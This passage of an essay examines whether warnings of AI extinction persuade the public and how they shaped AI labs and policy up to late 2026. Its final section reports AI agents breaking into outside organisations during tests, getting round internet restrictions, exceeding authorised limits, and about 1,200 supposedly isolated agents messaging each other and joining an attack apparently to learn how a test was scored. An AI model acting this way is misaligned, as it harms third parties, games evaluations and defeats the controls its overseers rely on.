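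The public can't easily count how often extinction warnings are wrong. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour or so, but a forecast of extinction within thirty years can't be proved wrong until those years have passed. In the meantime, people may judge it by how other predictions turned out. The commentator Andrew Doyle, for example, says that people jaded by climate alarmists will instinctively dismiss warnings about AI, and mentions an ecologist who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026. He gives no evidence that people react this way.

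James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, dismisses fears of extinction from AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics. One of his examples is a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which he contrasts with seven million deaths from Covid-19. That figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer than he allows.

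The weather research supports giving probabilities and being careful with dates. If someone announces that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, people will have a reason to ignore that person in 2031, when the danger may be greater. Someone who had put the chance at 10% would have a better defence, though probably not every listener would accept it.

### Forecasts as exercises of power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a more general case against forecasts in *Prophecy* (2026). She argues that statements about the future are never facts, because what they describe doesn't exist yet. She told Warburton in *The best books on Prophecy* that they often work as "veiled commands". For example, someone who says there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students to study something else. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future*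 (2026) quotes the lesson she most wants readers to remember: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge."

Véliz thinks a prophecy has most power over people who believe it. Oedipus fulfilled his prophecy by fleeing from it, and would probably have escaped it if he had laughed it off. She told The Irish Times in September 2026 that paying so much attention to forecasts of AI doom and panicking over them increases the risk. Frightened people may become paralysed, or give power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She warns especially against companies that sell protection from risks they are helping to create.

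Véliz also thinks the forecasts contain little information. In 2023 one group of nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but that the spread shows "we are clueless". Part of the spread arises because the groups forecast different outcomes by different dates. Even if nobody knows how large the risk is, that isn't a reason to treat it as small.

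Martin Cohen, reviewing the book for The Philosopher, objects to Véliz's advice to live in the present and lose interest in worldly power. People who want to stop the bombing of civilians, or protect indigenous peoples from extermination, have to think about possible futures and try to influence those in power. So do people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. If they keep quiet, the companies building AI will still make predictions, mostly that everyone will need their products.

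Véliz leaves room for this reply, since she accepts that a prediction can be a warning. She also praises Hannah Arendt's point that the right response to a threatened murder is to rescue the victim, not to debate with the murderer. Her argument is strongest against people who say a technology is coming whatever anyone does, because that claim discourages resistance. It is much weaker against a conditional warning, such as "if companies build this, it may kill us, so governments should stop them". That warning is also a command, but an open one, for governments to take power away from the companies.

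## How people respond to frightening messages

Véliz fears that forecasts of doom paralyse people. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear does this, mostly using warnings about health. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated talks on tooth decay, which varied in how gruesome they were. A week later, more students had moved towards the recommended way of brushing than away from it, by 36 percentage points after the mildest talk but only 8 after the most gruesome.

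According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three ways people defend themselves against an alarming talk. People let their attention wander, turn against the speaker, or avoid the subject afterwards, for example by forgetting what they heard or deciding that the threat is minor.

In many later experiments, by contrast, the more frightening message persuaded more people. A theory of fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat) therefore has to explain why fear works in some cases and not others.

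### Acting on the danger or on the fear

The best-known attempt to explain how people respond to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, someone who reads a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

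Frightened people try to reduce the danger if they believe that a response would work and that they can carry it out. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce the fear instead, through denial, avoidance or anger at whoever frightened them. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a report on a trial of stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, calls these two responses danger control and fear control.

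Suppose a family gets a leaflet from the council about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer. If the leaflet also describes a cheap kit that detects the gas and a fan that a builder can install to remove most of it, the family may well order the kit. If it only describes the cancer, they can still ease their fear by deciding that the council always exaggerates.

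The model therefore predicts that more fear helps when people feel able to act and does nothing, or does harm, when they don't.

### The average effect of a fear appeal

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and the researchers averaged the results when a study measured more than one.

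The average effect was fairly small, with a d of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if there were no effect.

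Messages with an efficacy statement, which tells people that the recommended action works or that they can do it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Messages also worked better when they asked for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), rather than something they must keep doing, such as exercise (0.21). Messages worked better on groups with more women.

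Only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison between moderate and high levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so there was no sign that additional fear helped. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that more fear has no further effect beyond a certain point, but they want more research to confirm this.

They also conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This conclusion is about averages for broad types of message, and some individual studies did find harm. In a 1966 experiment by Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts, more frightening material about lung cancer made smokers much less likely to have a chest X-ray (an effect of −1.57 among 52 smokers). Smokers may have more reason than most people to fear what an X-ray would show.

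Results varied widely between studies, and efficacy statements explain only part of the variation. Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella (2009) found that a frightening message strengthened smokers' intention to quit by 0.81 when it came with strong reassurance about quitting, but had almost no effect (−0.01) with weak reassurance. Witte's model predicts this difference. But in an experiment on tetanus vaccination, frightening messages worked about equally well with an efficacy statement (0.52) and without one (0.59).

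### Why experts disagree about the same studies

Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication* (2013), reached a much less favourable conclusion. They accepted only experiments that measured people's behaviour, not just their thoughts or intentions, and that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that a strong threat came with strong reassurance for some people and weak reassurance for others. Only six studies qualified, and in these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

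In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and three colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals at all. At least seven published commentaries followed. In one, *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, White and Albarracín (2018) replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Both camps were defending their own earlier work, and Dolores Albarracín had co-written the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a campaign group, thinks they don't work.

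Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked whether frightening messages persuade people on average, so they could use nearly every experiment, including many that measured only attitudes. Peters and colleagues asked whether adding fear changes the behaviour of people who feel unable to act. That question is closer to Witte's theory, but they used only six studies, and choosing a different six might have given a different answer.

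Low efficacy also means different things in the two reviews. Tannenbaum and colleagues record whether a message included an efficacy statement, which doesn't show how capable its readers felt. Most people, for example, know how to get a vaccination without a leaflet explaining it. Some of the messages behind the figure of 0.21 probably went to people who already felt confident, so the figure doesn't show that fear works on people who feel helpless.

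Smokers are an obvious example of people who often feel helpless. John Malouff explains in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* that Kok and colleagues based their case largely on the claims that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence in their ability to quit. If both claims are true, frightening pictures on cigarette packets are a poor policy even though the average fear appeal works.

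On almost any topic, there is less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in vaccination rates between people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

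### Does the recommended action work?

In the largest recent review, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), Bigsby and Albarracín tried to find out which kind of reassurance matters. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect was 0.31, about the same as before.

Messages had a clearly larger effect when they included a statement that the recommended action works (0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out). Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). This was surprising because, in Witte's model, people need both.

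The second result is less secure than the first. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of reassurance separately, a 1987 study of exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux. Each group had 40 people, and in Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for the study, the frightening message worked best with no reassurance of either kind. Researchers also tend to test easy actions, such as using a condom or having a check-up. People may not need encouragement for these but could still need it for something difficult.

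Effects also depended heavily on the subject of the warning, even after Bigsby and Albarracín allowed for differences in reassurance:

| Topic | Comparisons | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| Vaccines, other diseases and weight | 30 | 0.52 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 33 | 0.32 |
| Smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| Driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| Environment and society | 11 | 0.06 |

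Warnings about the environment and society came last among the topics in the review. They most resemble warnings about catastrophe, because readers can't protect themselves by acting alone. This result rests on only eleven comparisons, which also differ from the cancer studies in other ways, but the gap is large. Averages that come mostly from health research therefore probably overstate the effect of warnings about global dangers.

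### Fear and the climate

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, reported two British studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to make it seem distant and leave people feeling helpless. Images connected with everyday life, such as saving energy at home, gave people more sense that they could help.

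Both studies were small and relied mainly on what participants said about the images. Neither measured whether anyone later used less energy or put pressure on a politician. They therefore don't prove that gloomy messages don't work, although campaigners often cite them as proof.

A much larger experiment did test behaviour. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or a control group, with about 5,000 people in each group. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" text about the effects of climate change. Others included writing a letter to someone in a future generation and reading about dangers close to home.

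The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also gave participants the tedious task of picking out certain numbers from a long list, and paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

The gloomy text increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The biggest gains in belief and policy support were 2.3% and 2.6%, and came from other interventions. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. People who had just spent time on an intervention may have had less patience left for a boring task, in which case we can infer little from the drop about their concern for the climate.

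The contrast between sharing and planting trees fits the idea that fear prompts people to act, but mostly in easy ways. Sharing a warning could still do more about climate change than planting eight trees, which does almost nothing, because the warning might reach a voter or an official. It might also spread despair. The experiment measured only whether people said they would share the post, not who would have read it or what those readers would have done.

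### Testing messages about AI

Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors ran the message test in the CFG paper on campaigning about AI to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

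Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which had modest scores. Extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should focus on harms that people can relate to their own lives.

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Forcing people to choose is a good way to separate messages that would all score highly on a rating scale. But the ranking is relative, so all six themes could be persuasive, or none. The test had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody had the chance to sign a real petition. People are also not very good at predicting what would move them to act.

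Three messages per theme are too few to separate the effect of the theme from the effect of the wording. A single message sharply lowered the score for mental health. In it, someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. A better-worded message might also have raised the score for extinction.

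The researchers' own focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore be frightening and relevant without leading people to demand regulation. Children may be a better subject for a campaign, since parents can't deal with a badly designed chatbot by learning new skills.

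Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute extinction's poor results to "terror management theory", which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and confirmed none of them. Messages that mentioned death had a positive effect on average, on the same day (0.16) and more than two weeks later (0.35). Those messages were about the reader's own death, from smoking for instance, so the results don't establish how people react to the prospect of everyone dying. But they make it hard to believe that most people can't listen to a warning about death.

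Trippenbach and colleagues wrote as campaigners who want public pressure for AI regulation and take the risk of extinction seriously. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might instead end with age limits on chatbots. Even the message that did best in the survey could fail in this way, because a law that satisfied worried parents might do nothing about the most dangerous systems.

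### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) reported a more favourable result for talk of extinction in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he summarised the book's argument at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

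About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after, in which they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by less, from about 51% to 57%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer afterwards and six gave a lower one.

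Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support an explanation.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no control group, and people asked the same question before and after a persuasive talk may guess which answer the organisers want. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk annoyed them. Soares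 was also studying the effect of his own talk, although he and Kestin list most of these problems.

Even so, the survey is some evidence against the idea that a blunt warning of extinction makes people stop listening. Confidence in the estimates rose as well. The Harvard result looks very different from the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, perhaps partly because a willing audience with an hour to spare can follow an argument that one sentence in a survey can't convey. Hoes and Gilardi, who did have a control group, also found that extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but none of these findings shows that people acted on the warnings.

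### Worry without priority

Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has stayed fairly steady. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. It is easy to agree that preventing extinction "should be a global priority", especially when respondents don't have to say what should become a lower priority.

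Their data on internet searches show a similar gap. The statement on extinction that hundreds of leading AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023 produced a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" and hardly any in searches for "AI regulation". Searches for regulation rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. The reports about this one death apparently led more people to look up regulation than the statement did, though search data can't show why people searched or whether they then took any action.

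Good intentions lead to action less often than people expect. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Most of those experiments concerned things people could do for themselves, whereas a voter who wants safer AI also needs a candidate who agrees, a bill to support and enough other voters.

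### From private dangers to shared ones

In the review by Bigsby and Albarracín, the reassurance that most strengthened fear appeals was that the reader's own action would work. A smoker who quits, for example, lowers their own risk of cancer whether or not anyone else does. Campaigners can't honestly offer that reassurance to someone signing a petition about AI, because even if a million signatures cut the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, each would account for only a millionth of a point.

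A campaigner can say that people would succeed if enough of them acted together, and there is some reason to think this matters. Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues (2008) combined studies of why people join protests and similar efforts. People were more willing to take part if they believed the group could achieve its aim, felt a sense of injustice, or identified with the group. Each correlation was around 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most of this research was not experimental, so taking part may also have made people more hopeful.

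The campaign against nuclear weapons shows that fear of a global catastrophe can lead people to protest. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York for a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. That autumn, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held referendums on them. Nobody could protect themselves from nuclear war by voting, but the movement's demand was easy to understand, and the two governments could have carried it out.

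Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI disaster because millions of people still remembered bombed cities. That difference is real, but it doesn't mean extinction warnings can't work. It suggests they might work better with a believable account of how the disaster would happen and a clear demand. Survey messages of a sentence or two are too short to include either.

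Political campaigns also have an advantage over health campaigns, because they don't need to change most people's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read an alarming article, 2,000 decide to write to the same legislator, and 500 do. A health campaign that changed only 500 people's habits would be a failure, since the other 99,500 would be as much at risk as before. But 500 letters may get a legislator's attention, and a law would protect people who never read the article. An alarming message could therefore matter even if its average effect is too small for an experiment to detect, as long as the few people who act on it are persistent.

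Witte's model suggests that warnings should work best on people who have the power to act. The scientists who publicised mirror life, for example, wanted to reach researchers and funders, who had no reason to feel helpless. Officials and AI developers are in a similar position, although a developer who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway may feel powerless. Research on fear appeals is only a rough guide to how such people react, because its participants are usually members of the public or students. In almost half of the samples that Bigsby and Albarracín used, the participants were aged 18 to 22.

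## Whether warnings about AI slowed its development or sped it up

AI developers have more power over the risk than any other audience, and some of them heard the warnings before they had built anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent about two decades warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the company DeepMind raise money, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

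Altman may have been teasing a critic, but others take the idea seriously. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post that quotes his remark, suggests that engineers who hear about the danger may find AI irresistible or inevitable, and that investors may see a huge opportunity. Other critics say that warnings advertise the product or encourage governments to treat AI as an arms race. Defenders reply that the warnings created a field of safety research, along with institutes and laws that would not otherwise exist. Both sides could be right, in which case the question is which effect was larger.

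### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which most researchers then considered a fringe idea. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that all three had some connection with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

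Thiel and Yudkowsky both took part in the Singularity Summit, a conference about a future in which machines outthink people. *The New Atlantis* describes a 2009 panel where both men talked about saving the world. Hassabis met Thiel at the following year's conference. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that there was no plan B, because nobody but Thiel was crazy enough to invest.

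Without this circle, DeepMind might not have got started in 2010. But the circle included many people who were enthusiastic about AI as well as people who worried about it, and Legg's ambition didn't begin with a warning. He told TIME that he came to expect human-level AI by about 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a mostly cheerful book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was unfashionable. According to *Book review*, an article about Mallaby's biography, he stopped investing by late 2012 because the work had become too expensive and too mainstream.

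Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is easier to trace to a warning. He told Hassabis that he planned to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there and destroy them. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested to stay close to the technology. Larry Page, who then ran Google, became interested for a different reason, after seeing its software play Atari games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, nearly 300 times what Thiel's firm had first put in.

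### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The evidence about OpenAI is better because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

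Both men knew the warnings well. Three months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk had also recommended. At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk argued with Page about whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI.

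Altman's email is strong evidence because he wrote it privately, before he had an AI company to promote. It also suggests that the warning wasn't enough by itself. Altman's fear led him to found a company because he believed nobody could stop AI. Someone equally frightened who thought governments could stop it might have lobbied them instead.

OpenAI's founders feared a rival as well as AI itself. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and two other founders recalled his concern that Hassabis could create a dictatorship. According to Fortune (2024), Musk later tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, which he thought had at least a small chance of being a "counterweight to Google". An ambitious entrepreneur might have wanted to compete with Google even if nobody had thought AI was dangerous.

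Similar reasoning then led to another competitor. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought the company had become too commercial, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. Two years later it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Mallaby says every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war". By June 2026, he was worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and calling for "smart regulation" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

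### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings help AI companies sell their products. He reasons that customers who think an AI system could end civilisation will assume it can manage their emails. He accepts that the danger may be real and that a warning can be both honest and good for business.

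The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, is harsher and calls the practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks a company should stop work at once if it believes such warnings, and that otherwise it is frightening millions of people for money.

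A company could also believe the warnings and think that stopping alone would leave the technology to somebody worse. That belief is convenient for the company, but Altman's email suggests that he held it before he had anything to sell. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil-fuel companies hid the dangers of their products. Announcing that a product may kill its customers would be a very unusual way for AI companies to advertise it.

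Serazio notes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. The timing proves little about whether the letter attracted the money, because investors had been able to try ChatGPT for themselves since its release four months earlier. Microsoft had also announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, that January.

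Anthropic's stock-market debut was a partial test of whether warnings about AI deter investors. On 19 November 2026, about two months after one of its senior researchers had said AI might kill everyone, its shares rose 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) explains that buying them could be sensible, because shareholders will profit if the fears are overblown and money will no longer matter if they are right. The rise shows that warnings didn't scare investors off, but not that warnings attracted them. A rise of that size is also typical, as the economist Jay Ritter has found that new American shares have gained almost 19% on average on their first day since 1980.

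A call to slow AI development is a worse advertisement for an AI company than a claim that AI is powerful, because a slowdown could cost shareholders money. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that investors were weighing the potential cost after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September.

Warnings don't necessarily deter recruits either. Legg used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim told TIME that conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she still became DeepMind's chief operating officer.

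### The language of an arms race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Officials who think the first country to build powerful AI will dominate the others have a reason to skip precautions and refuse to cooperate. If their rivals reason the same way, a real race begins. That race could also lead to conflict, and the winner might abuse its power. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adds that a race, real or imagined, makes dialogue between research groups less likely.

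Extinction warnings can encourage talk of an AI race, because a technology that could defeat all of humanity could presumably defeat an enemy. Altman's phrase "Manhattan Project" makes the connection plain. But politicians can talk about a race without mentioning extinction. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European regulation. He could have made much the same argument about a technology that poses no extinction risk, such as batteries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use national security to argue against rules.

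China's interest in AI doesn't seem to have depended on warnings either. In 2012 the Chinese internet company Baidu offered the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students $12 million to join it. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of Go, an ancient Chinese board game, before an audience of 200 million. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion in May 2017, and two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Seeing what AI could do probably impressed officials more than any essay warning of catastrophe.

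In the title of an article cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely accuses "China hawks" of manufacturing the AI race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition as a whole, since AI has many uses besides weapons, though they accept that countries could race to build military AI. People who warn about extinction can therefore stop using the term "arms race" without weakening their case.

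### Four things that warnings helped to create

Because of their fears about AI, DeepMind's founders demanded when they sold the company that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused the conditions, so they chose Google. The conditions did not give them lasting control. Google already owned the company when the ethics board first met in August 2015, and in February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

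Warnings also helped make safety research a career. Legg recalled in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, would work on the subject only part-time because he feared for his career. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the two groups had mostly not talked before, and each thought the other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. Musk, who attended, gave $10 million for safety research later that month. Without fears about AI, probably nobody would have funded this work in 2015.

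Some safety research has also made AI more useful and helped to start the commercial boom. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. They saw it as a step towards safe AI, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the work did more good than harm and that others would have developed the method before long.

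Britain's AI Safety Institute has an unusually clear link to a warning. When the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it in October 2023, he quoted the statement on extinction risk from AI that researchers and executives had signed in May. The release of ChatGPT was probably also necessary for the institute's creation, because researchers had issued warnings for years without any government setting up such a body. The institute tests powerful models but can't stop a company from releasing one.

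California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control, an idea that comes from earlier warnings about AI. But the law is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year earlier and which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

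None of these measures made a leading company stop work. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it weakened that promise so that it no longer has to pause if it lacks a clear lead over competitors.

### September 2026

The debate reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly agreed with him, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very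 soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title resembled that of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The AI researcher David Krueger said that slowing down alone would not be enough to avoid disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

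President Donald Trump rejected new restrictions, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) described a struggle to turn warnings into action in *The AI Tipping Point*.

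By mid-November the companies were releasing new models again. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and two from Google. The warnings had become more urgent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

The main new evidence Lifland's group cited was a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because its models were helping with the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. OpenAI then published fuller data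 on its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which is the most concrete result so far of the promises made in September. But the September warnings can't have led to all of METR's access, because its researchers must have started by about 20 August, before Coxon resigned, to finish 11 weeks of work by 5 November. In late November outsiders still depended on company policy for access, while requirements for independent audits were developing only slowly in state laws, Congress and agreements with the White House.

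### What made companies pause

Some companies slowed down in 2026. The table shows when the main pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic became public and what had happened before each one.

| Date | What the company did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company's systems |
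| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI said it would pause most other training and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent in training had got round internet restrictions |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI was shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |

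The break-in that led to the first pause happened between 11 and 13 July. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computers, the agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

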